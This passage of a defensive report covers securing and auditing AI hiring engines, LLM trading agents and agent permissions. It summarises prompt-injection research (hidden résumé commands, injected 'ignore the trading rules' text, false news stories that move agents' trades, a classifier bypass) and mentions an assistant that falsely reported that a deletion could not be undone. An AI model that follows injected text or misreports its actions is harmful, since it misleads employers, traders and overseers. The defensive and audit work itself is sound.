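The detector classifies 98% of résumés correctly, but about two in three of the people it flags are innocent because honest applicants outnumber cheats by 99 to one. Even if it caught all 100 cheats, 66% of the people flagged would still be innocent. If cheating became half as common, that share would rise to about 81%.

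Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference. The hand-checked samples imply that the cheaper hireEZ detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of honest résumés. At that rate, the example would produce about 20 false alarms instead of 198, and one in six flagged applicants would be innocent. That is accurate enough for choosing which résumés a person should check, but not for rejecting applicants automatically.

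A fair procedure would go roughly like this.

1. Score the visible text of the flagged résumé in the same way as everyone else's, so that the flag itself costs the applicant nothing.
2. Show a trained reviewer the page and the hidden excerpt side by side. The reviewer decides whether the text could influence a hiring decision and whether a template or file conversion could explain it.
3. If there is an innocent explanation, clear the flag and delete it from the applicant's profile, so that it does not follow them to their next application.
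4. If the text looks deliberate, tell the applicant what the reviewer found and ask for an explanation before anyone rejects them for it. A CV-writing service may have added the text without their knowledge.
5. Have someone other than the reviewer decide, under a policy that the company published before applications opened.
6. Record each outcome and look for clusters of false alarms. Barach points out that unusual formatting depends on the tools an applicant has, so errors may fall more heavily on some groups. The same records are useful in the bias audits that some laws require.

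At three minutes each (another invented figure), the 293 flags would take about 15 hours to review, which is not much for 10,000 applications.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only visible text | Hidden keywords, experience and commands | Anything in plain sight | Reading errors on unusual layouts |
| Extracting facts before scoring | Self-praise and many commands | Invented facts | Missed or misread qualifications |
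| Scoring twice with altered wording | Results that depend on phrasing or order | Text that works both times | Twice the model cost |
| Human review near the threshold | Small boosts that carry someone over the line | Large boosts that carry someone well past it | Staff time |
| Change control on thresholds | Careless or unauthorised changes to the cut-off | Anything in the application | Slower changes |

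Reading only visible text should come first, because it removes the kind of manipulation applicants use most, without accusing anyone. The software draws the page as a person would see it and discards the rest. It has to handle the formats applicants send, and Barach's tool does not yet cover PDF or Word files. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar step for grant applications, converting each document to a standard form before scoring. It also makes detecting injection attempts a scored part of the evaluation. If that score affects who gets the grant, a false alarm costs an honest applicant money.

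Extraction splits scoring into two steps. The first fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience and each required qualification, and records the passage that supports each entry. The second scores only those fields, so a sentence calling the candidate exceptional is left out. Baxi and colleagues recommend this approach, but it does not protect against invented facts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many screening systems already extract fields, and that this is one reason applicants put skills rather than commands in hidden text. If the system also reads only visible text, applicants who cheat must put their false claims where a recruiter or referee may notice them.

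The extraction step needs its own test. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications and had models check for each one, the models detected between 26% and 87% of the omissions, depending on the model. The supporting passages let a reviewer see at once when an entry has no evidence for it. They also help to expose attacks. In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a model's decision, the explanation contained a new error, such as listing a missing qualification as met.

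None of these experiments tested scoring twice as a defence, though the order effects are a good argument for it. If a candidate scores 74 under one wording and 58 under another, and the cut-off is 70, the company should not rely on either score. Agreement between the two scores is less informative, because a false claim can raise both. To catch manipulation, it is better to keep the wording fixed and remove hidden text and self-praise from the résumé before the second run. Any large difference between the scores then comes from material that should not have counted.

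Human review near the threshold works for modest score boosts. If reviewers read every application scored between 65 and 75, they will see one that hidden text raised from 66 to 72, but not one that it raised from 40 to 95. They should therefore also read a random sample of clear passes, and one of clear rejections to catch the engine's other mistakes. Experienced reviewers often disagree about who is a good match, so they should check the facts behind a score, which is easier to do consistently than giving a new one.

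The threshold should be under the same change control as a system prompt, with a second person approving each change. That person should see a replay of recent applications showing who would newly pass or fail. A replay is also necessary when the model changes. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off at which a model's scores best matched its own pass-or-fail decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 can therefore mean a pass on one model and a failure on another. These results do not establish the correct cut-offs for hiring, because the models' decisions may be wrong.

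The company should also keep flagged applications out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. It should compare each retrained model with the previous one on a fixed set of cases whose outcomes people have checked. Those cases must stay out of the training data, or the new model may do well on them only because it was trained on the answers.

A company can test these defences with pairs of invented applications. It can write 50 ordinary résumés, add hidden text listing extra skills to a copy of each, and send both versions through the live process. The two versions should get the same score, apart from the variation between two runs of the same résumé. The test should also include résumés with odd templates and stray marks from file conversion, to measure how often the defences penalise honest applicants.

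## Controlling trading algorithms and trading agents

A trading algorithm places its own orders and can complete thousands of wrong trades before anyone has looked at the first, whereas people may not act on a hiring engine's scores for days. The controls that limit the damage therefore have to work without human intervention. Most of these controls predate LLMs, and the best-documented incident that shows why they are needed involved no attacker.

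### How 45 minutes of trading cost Knight Capital $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on the events of 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

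1. Knight's order router took in customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. It once had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.
2. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
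4. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. Orders that reached the eighth server then switched on Power Peg. With no working count, it kept trading after the customers' orders were full. While handling 212 of them, the router sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares.
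6. Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading.

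The SEC counted over 4 million trades, so the average trade was only about 100 shares. A check on the size of each order would have found nothing unusual.

### Five controls, and Knight replayed with each

The last column of the table gives the estimated outcome if Knight had added only that control. The estimates assume that the unwanted positions grew evenly to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second, and that Knight would have lost about 7% of their value in each case.

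| Control | Where it sits | What Knight had | Replay with the control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks on each order | Between the router and the exchange | A price cap that did not cover these 212 orders | Most orders pass, so most of the loss remains |
| Comparison of orders sent with orders received | Between the router and the exchange | Nothing at this point | Trading stops as each customer's order fills; almost no loss |
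| Capital limit that blocks new orders | Between the record of positions and the router | A $2 million limit that blocked nothing | Trading halts in about a second; loss of about $140,000 |
| Release control | Before new code goes live | No second check | A colleague finds the eighth server; no loss |
| Stop switch | Outside the router, with a person who may use it | No procedure for disconnecting | Pressed after five minutes, a loss of about $51 million |

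Knight had set a $2 million capital limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

An enforced limit also needs up-to-date position data. If the data had arrived ten seconds late, Knight would have built up about $25 million of shares before the halt, at a cost of about $1.7 million. A broker of Knight's size might also find a $2 million limit too tight on an ordinary day. A limit of $200 million (an invented figure) would have stopped trading after about 80 seconds and cost about $14 million, or 3% of the actual loss.

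A stop switch must block new orders as well as cancel waiting ones. Knight's orders were turning into trades, and the router would have replaced any that staff cancelled. A stop switch also does not undo trades, so if Knight had used one five minutes in, it would still have held about $740 million of unwanted positions.

Release control would have been the cheapest way to prevent this accident, but it does not stop a fault that gets through review. Knight had already made the mistake of fixing one cause at a time. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. A firm that can add only one control should choose the enforced capital limit, because it works whatever causes the bad orders.

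### The rules in force

The US already required most of this in 2012. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5. eCFR's *Title 17*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, still listed the rule in July 2026. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. It must also block duplicate orders and orders outside set price or size limits, checked individually or over a short period. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

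Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the router itself failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. Article 12 requires investment firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Article 15 requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and limits on order value, order volume and the number of messages a firm sends. Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry* lists the article as applying since January 2018, with no known changes. The chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires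 firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

RTS 6 does not mention AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a law firm's note, explains that the EU's markets supervisor, ESMA, nevertheless expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February, is not binding, but three of its points matter to anyone running an LLM agent:

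- Trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves every order. Software that only points out an opportunity does not count, provided no algorithm carries out the trade.
- Firms must retest after a material change. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine learning component and replacing a data feed, and it warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change.
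- A firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying. It must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent, so an off switch that only the supplier can operate is not enough.

### Agents that trade on the news

Some brokers now let customers' own AI agents place trades. Robinhood, a US retail broker, opened a trial in 2026, and Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested what such an agent does when someone publishes a false story.

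Wang and Saxena consider an attacker who can only post text in places where a trading agent collects news. The agent is a 130-line program built around GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model. It receives prices, technical indicators, its current position and the news, then chooses to buy, sell or hold and gives a number of shares. Wang and Saxena collected about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. They counted an attack as successful if the added text changed the action or the number of shares.

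| Added text | Model | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, such as to ignore the trading rules | GPT-4o-mini | 14% |
| False market information | GPT-4o-mini | 62% |
| Twelve strong false stories, marked as adversarial | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| The same stories as ordinary headlines | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |
| The same stories as ordinary headlines | Three other models | 60% to 72% |

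The injected instructions mostly failed because they were irrelevant to the agent's task. The agent was told to trade on evidence, and a demand to ignore that order is not evidence about a company. But a false report that the chief executive has been arrested is the kind of text the agent is supposed to act on. Designs that stop prompt injection by separating instructions from data don't help against such a report, because the agent uses it as data.

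The 14% and the 46% come from different models and different sets of attacks, so the fair comparison is between 14% and 62%. A quarter of the instruction tests tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have, and leaving those out raises the 14% to 16%. The Claude results also show that a company that tested the model only with clearly marked false stories would have concluded that it was immune.

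The wording of a story may matter more than its content. Removing either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although that test covered one stock and five runs per version. Even if the effect is general, filtering on these features would work poorly because real breaking news also names its source and sounds urgent. Wang and Saxena argue that no filter that reads only the text can tell a false report from a true one written the same way. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not weaken the attack either.

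When three analyst models reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trading model, attacks changed 9% of decisions, compared with 75% for a single model on the same eight stocks. When the analysts debated each other instead, the rate was 74%, because the debate made the false story look like a consensus.

An attack that changes trading decisions does not always lose the victim money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks with $10,000 accounts. Repeated false good news left the victims $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, because it made them buy in a rising market. Repeated false bad news cost them $309. To profit, the attacker would need their own money to trade ahead of the victims or against them.

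Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, also found that false news reduced returns without ruining the account. They gave agents $5,000 each and replayed one October's trading in about 100 large US stocks, with no fees. An agent free to choose its own tools and actions earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with false news, a difference of about $320. Its largest holding in a single stock reached nearly 80% of its money with either kind of news. A cap on how much it could put into one stock would therefore have been useful even without an attack.

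A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% under the same false news and never had more than 19% in one stock. It also kept almost three quarters of its money in cash, which limited how much the false news could affect it. Yan and colleagues attribute its steadiness to these structural limits rather than to any ability to recognise false stories.

### When many agents read the same story

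Losses of a few hundred dollars would matter more if thousands of agents made the same trade at once. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about "herding behavior" and related risks from such agents.

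The paper reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. None describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the model, and one popular design took more than four minutes to reach a decision. Code is available for seven of the designs, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. None of it can place a real order either. The finding is therefore a warning to anyone who connects such code to a broker, but it is weak evidence about the products brokers already run.

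To estimate how much harm the missing limits could do, the researchers asked three recent small models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations. After one unsourced report of an SEC investigation, two of the models always sold and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. The researchers then simulated a market for one stock in which hundreds of agents traded at the measured rates. The table shows the average maximum price fall with 400 agents that follow the DeepSeek model's answers.

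| Control | After a false headline | In a crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Agents act only on news that a second source confirms | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Agents stop trading after a set loss, with a cap on position size | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic ten-minute halt after a sharp price fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |

Checking the news removed the effect of the false headline but had no effect on agents that sell because the price is falling. The automatic halt helped in both cases because it responds to prices without using the model. It also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong, between 0 and 2.4 times an hour depending on the model.

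Stop-losses, which are meant to limit losses by selling automatically once the price has fallen by a set amount, made things much worse in the simulation. Set at 3%, they turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than 50%, because each round of sales triggered the next. A loss limit for an agent should therefore stop it from trading and leave a person to deal with the position.

The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average price that sets the pause's trigger fell as they arrived.

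### How far this carries over to a real desk

These results apply best to retail customers whose agents read public posts and trade without asking for approval. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The broker's checks might not protect these customers, because the orders can fall within the customer's limit. In the news study, a false story typically led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place about $16,000 of orders.

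A professional trading desk differs in ways that neither study tested. It may pay for verified news, employ people to watch its positions and have a capital limit that the agent cannot change. The models in the news study are also well behind current models. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, still changed 45% of its decisions under five selected attacks, about the same as the older GPT-4o. That suggests newer models won't solve the problem by themselves, though the rate may differ for GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

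The simulated crashes also depend on the assumptions that the stock is thinly traded and that all the agents make decisions every four minutes. Selling $12 million of the stock over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. A market five times as deep needed about 1,500 agents to crash. The mechanism is plausible, but how many agents it would take to crash a real market is unknown.

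The same two researchers wrote the news study and the review, so the papers are not independent evidence. TradeTrap comes from a different group and supports the narrower finding that false news changes what these agents buy.

### Which controls still work against a false story

Suppose a company's agent holds $4 million of one stock (the figures are invented). A single website reports that the issuer's chief executive has been arrested, and the agent sells everything at 3% below the last price.

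The order passes a $5 million size limit and a 5% price collar. The agent decided to trade by itself, so there is no customer order to compare it with. Release control does not apply because nobody changed the code. The position limit would stop the agent from buying too much on false good news, but it allows this sale because selling reduces the position. A stop switch could prevent the next trade but not this one. If the story is false and the price recovers, buying the shares back costs the company $120,000.

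The company could add a rule that the agent may sell at most 10% of a holding based on a report from one source, and may sell the rest only after an independent source confirms the report. Ordinary software outside the model would enforce the 10% limit. A false story would then cost the company $12,000 instead of $120,000.

The rule costs money when the story is true. If the price has fallen 8% by the time the story is confirmed, the remaining $3.6 million of shares sells for 5 percentage points less than it would have immediately, which costs $180,000. On these figures, the rule pays for itself only if more than 62.5% of such single-source reports are false. That is likely for anonymous posts and unlikely for a good news agency, so the company should set the percentage separately for each kind of source.

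Confirmation by a second outlet can also fail, for instance when that outlet has copied the first. Checking who published a story is not enough either. Wang and Saxena's review replayed four real hoaxes spread through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, and a check of the source's name would probably have passed all four. The capital limit therefore has to remain as a backstop to the news rule, along with a daily cap on how much the agent may buy or sell.

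A desk can test these controls before it gives an agent real money.

1. Set a capital limit to a very low figure in a test account and place an order above it. The system should refuse the order, not just report it.
2. Send many 100-share orders that each pass the size check but together exceed the limit. This is the pattern that Knight's controls missed.
3. Press the stop switch during a rehearsal and count the orders that still leave.
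4. Put invented headlines into a copy of the agent's news feed, unmarked and in the style of the real ones, and record how far each one moves the position. Replay old headlines that turned out to be true as well, to see what the restrictions would have cost.

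## Auditing a system that is already in use

Most AI systems are already in use when someone first asks whether they are secure, so an auditor has to judge them from records and tests. There are several kinds of audit, and passing one is little evidence that a system would pass the others. A hiring engine, for example, can pass a bias audit even if strangers can open its applicants' records. Paradox.ai passed security audits despite having an account with the password 123456.

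Whoever commissions an audit should therefore decide which of these questions it has to answer.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Test | Sign of a paper exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is access limited? | Permissions exported from every connected service, beside those the system has used | Act as the system and try what it must not do | A policy document, but no record of anyone testing a refusal |
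| Does it resist attack? | Every attack tried, the version tested, and results with the defences off | New attacks by people who know the defences | A perfect score with no list of attacks |
| Are its decisions valid and fair? | Scores beside later outcomes; selection rates by group at the cut-off in use | Recheck a random sample, including rejections | One average pooled from many employers |
| Can someone reconstruct its actions? | Logs from the AI system and from the services it changes | Trace random transactions back to a request and an approval | The team under audit picks the examples |

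A hiring engine needs good answers to all four questions. A file assistant makes no decisions about people, so an auditor can focus on what it can access and how well it resists hostile text. In either case, the answers describe the system on the day of the test, so live monitoring has to cover the time between tests.

### Testing whether access is really limited

*Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports on a survey of IT and security leaders by Delinea, which sells identity security. Of those surveyed, 99.7% said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access, but only about 51% said their organisation checks access against the policy in real time. At nearly half of these organisations, an auditor who asked for the policy would receive one that an agent could break before anybody checked.

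The auditor should try to break it first. The inventory entry for the invented invoice agent allows payments of up to £50,000 each and £200,000 a day, only to suppliers' existing bank accounts. In a copy of the accounting system, the auditor uses the agent's identity to attempt:

1. a payment of £50,001;
2. five payments of £49,000 on one day, where the system should accept four and refuse the fifth;
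3. a payment to a bank account that is not on the supplier's record;
4. a payment that would normally succeed, after someone has revoked the agent's token.

The auditor learns more here from one well-chosen attempt to exceed each limit than from hundreds of random ones, because ordinary software applies a payment cap the same way every time. But the auditor has to repeat the attempts on every route into the system, since a cap on single payments may not apply to a file that uploads 200 payments at once. The copy's settings must also match the live system's, and the auditor should compare them line by line.

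A log without refusals can mean that the agent never exceeded its limits, or that the limits aren't connected to anything that enforces them, as at Knight Capital. An auditor can quickly find out whether the limits work by attempting an action that exceeds them and checking whether the system blocks it.

Comparing the permissions granted with those used can also show where a system has more access than it needs. If the invoice agent can delete supplier records but has not done so in 13 months, it probably doesn't need that permission, and the owner should have to justify keeping it.

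### What a clean red-team test proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts to get an assistant to leak a document, and none succeeds. If the assistant failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit.

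| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure weakens the result considerably, and the tester would then need 473 trials to support the same 1% limit. The tester must also set the number of trials beforehand, because anyone who stops when the results look good can make almost any system pass.

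The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the tester drew them at random from the attacks that matter. Many tests don't meet this condition. If the 300 trials were 30 attacks, each repeated ten times, and the system responded the same way every time an attack was repeated, the test amounts to 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%. If all the attacks arrived by e-mail, the limit doesn't apply to attacks through group chat.

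Some attacks would have failed even without the defences. The auditor can identify these by running all 300 against a copy with the defences off. If only 120 succeed there, the other 180 provide no evidence that the defences work. The limit for the kind of attack that can succeed without defences is then about 2.5%. If none succeeds with the defences off, the test was too weak to show whether the defences work.

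Auditors should also score a forbidden read as a failure, even if the model then refuses the forbidden action, as Gemini did in Zhao and Lin's tests.

Even a perfectly random test can't establish an upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success rate, because the attacker doesn't choose wordings at random. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets through. A random test of 300 wordings would have about a 74% chance of missing all such wordings. But an attacker who finds one can send it every time, and if the system reacts consistently, the failure rate would be 100% instead of the 0.1% expected in random tests. Aim Labs got EchoLeak past Microsoft's classifier in much this way.

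In a more demanding test, skilled testers read a description of the defences and can change their attack after each failure. If they fail too, an accurate report would be something like "two testers spent ten days on this version and did not get a document out". That result can't be expressed as a percentage, and a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might succeed.

An auditor can avoid part of this uncertainty by assuming that the attack on the model has worked. In a copy of the system, the auditor replaces the model with a script that makes the most harmful requests the model's tools allow, such as paying a stranger or sending a contract to an outside address. The requests that get through show the blast radius, which is the damage a compromised model could do. The result doesn't depend on skill at fooling the model, and the company can rerun the script after every change.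 For an agent with a few capped actions, this test should come before attempts to manipulate the model.

### Judging whether decisions are valid and fair

A score is valid if it predicts what the company uses it to predict. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the basic check, outcomes analysis, as comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. Suppose a lender's model put 2,000 borrowers in a group with a 4% predicted default rate (all figures in this part are invented). About 80 of them should default. If 180 do, the model is wrong about that group, whether the cause is a change in the economy or applicants misstating their income.

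Hiring is harder to check because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. A company can interview a random sample of people the engine rejected, mixed with people it passed, without showing the interviewers any scores. If the interviewers would hire 30% of the rejected group and 35% of the passed group, the engine is adding little. This is a rough check because interviewers disagree, but it is much better than a supplier's statement that the engine is accurate. The company can also submit pairs of résumés with and without hidden text, as in the test for hiring engines, to see whether applicants can manipulate the result.

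The usual measure of fairness in US hiring is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the engine selects 400 of 1,000 men and 280 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 28%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This guideline, called the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. The engine would have to select 40 more women to reach 0.8.

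The same ratio can mean little in a small group. If the engine selected 10 of 25 men and 7 of 25 women, the ratio would also be 0.70, but changing three decisions would remove the gap.

An impact ratio measures bias, not security. An engine with a ratio of 1.0 may still follow a command hidden in a résumé, and its database may not require a login. The ratio also doesn't measure validity, since an engine that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1.0 for every large group.

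### Reconstructing what an agent did

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When asked generally, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey covered 10 markets and came from Illumio (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that divides networks into segments to contain intruders, so it benefits when companies worry about what their agents can reach.

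The 70% includes organisations that handed over a single minor decision, so it does not mean that 70% leave their agents unsupervised. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% of the sample had given AI new authority without being able to audit every action. Nobody tested whether the 49% who said they could audit every action were able to do so. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports another survey, of 300 enterprise leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, ran that survey in February.

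An auditor can test the claim on the invoice agent in an afternoon or two.

1. Draw 59 payments at random from the bank statement.
2. For each one, ask the team to produce the invoice, the person or system that asked for the payment, the permission the agent relied on, any human approval, and the versions of the model and system prompt in use.
3. Draw entries from the agent's log and find the matching payments.
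4. Using the agent's account, try to change or delete a log entry.

An auditor should sample from the payment records before turning to the agent's log, because a sample drawn from the log would exclude any payment missing from it. If the team can trace every payment in a random sample of 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all payments are untraceable. Random sampling suits this purpose because most gaps in logs are accidents. It would probably miss three payments that a fraudster had hidden among thousands, so the auditor should also trace every payment above some amount.

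The log has to keep what the model actually received and what it returned. Asking the agent why it made a payment is no substitute, because a model can produce a plausible reason unrelated to the cause, and Replit's assistant falsely reported that nobody could undo its deletion. Running the request again doesn't help much either, because an LLM can respond differently to identical input, as the repeated queries to MetaPermit showed.

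The log is sensitive because it will contain contract terms, salaries and whatever else the system read. CodeWall's account of Lilli shows what an intruder can find in a store of plain-text chats. A company can keep the record of actions for years and the full text for a shorter time, with separate permission required to read each.

### Who should do the audit

The company's own staff know its systems and can repeat a test every month, but they may report to the manager whose project they are judging. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get the model changed. An analyst who finds an open endpoint but cannot persuade anyone to close it lacks that standing. Under the same guidance, internal audit stays out of building and validating models and instead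 judges whether others did that work rigorously.

The supplier can test a model on a scale that few customers could afford, and it knows when the model changes. But it wants to keep the customer, and it can't see which files or payment limits the customer has connected. The customer should treat the supplier's results as evidence about the model and run its own tests on the rest of the system. Suppliers often withhold code and training data as proprietary. The Federal Reserve tells banks that they still need to validate a supplier's model and compare its outputs with outcomes, which they can do without seeing inside it.

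An independent auditor is worth the cost when the harm falls on people outside the company, such as rejected applicants, or when a customer or regulator has to rely on the result. The auditor's independence is limited, because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. Independence also doesn't guarantee skill, so the company should ask which similar systems the auditor has tested and what it found.

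The contract can deal with some of this. The auditor should choose the samples and report every failure, including those the company fixed before the report came out. The report should go to someone above the system's owner, and the fee should not depend on the result. An auditor who also sells the tool or the repair has a reason to favour findings that lead to another sale. If a supplier hosts the system, the company needs the supplier's permission before anyone runs test attacks on it.

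Internal staff can test the invoice agent's access and logs every quarter, and an outside red team can test the agent once a year and after any large change. The hiring engine also needs an outside check of its decisions, which New York City has required since 2023.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates or employees in the city. Each year an independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if it publishes a ratio of 0.5,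 though other discrimination laws still apply.

For Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students checked the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Of the 267 with open jobs that the law could cover, only 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice about a tool. Nobody can tell from outside how many of the rest broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. An employer who decides that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several does not have to publish that decision or anything else. The title of *Null Compliance* (2024) refers to this situation, in which the absence of an audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

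In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find from the law's start to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not in comparisons by sex alone.

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported such gaps. A fairly small gap can change the result. Suppose an engine selects 40% of men and 360 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the engine rejected them, the women's rate would be 360 ÷ 1,200, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If all 200 were women and the engine selected them, the ratio would be 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits wherever an audit gave the number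 of unknowns, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share of ratios below 0.8 fell to 28%.

The law also lets auditors use data that have little to do with the employer. They may pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, they may use test data, and at least one audit assigned random scores to made-up applicants. Random scores give every group much the same result however the tool behaves, so that audit could not show how the tool treats different groups.

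For tools that produce a score, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so the reported ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above 85, and 20% of men and 12% of women do, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.60. The published audit would not show this disparity.

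One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm reported a failure. Clients with bad results may have kept them private or stopped using the tool, so readers can't assume the published results are typical.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one possible violation. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that these possible violations concerned the quality and methods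 of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, and how companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.

The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 companies also do not represent employers in general, because the department took them from researchers' lists of companies that had published something. The comparison is most informative about the department, whose reviewers had the same documents but found far less in them. DLA Piper reports that the reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

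The department mostly waits for complaints, and the auditors also tested the complaint process. Seventy-five percent of their test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply, especially since applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

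The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint handling and demonstrations of the tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to look into why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

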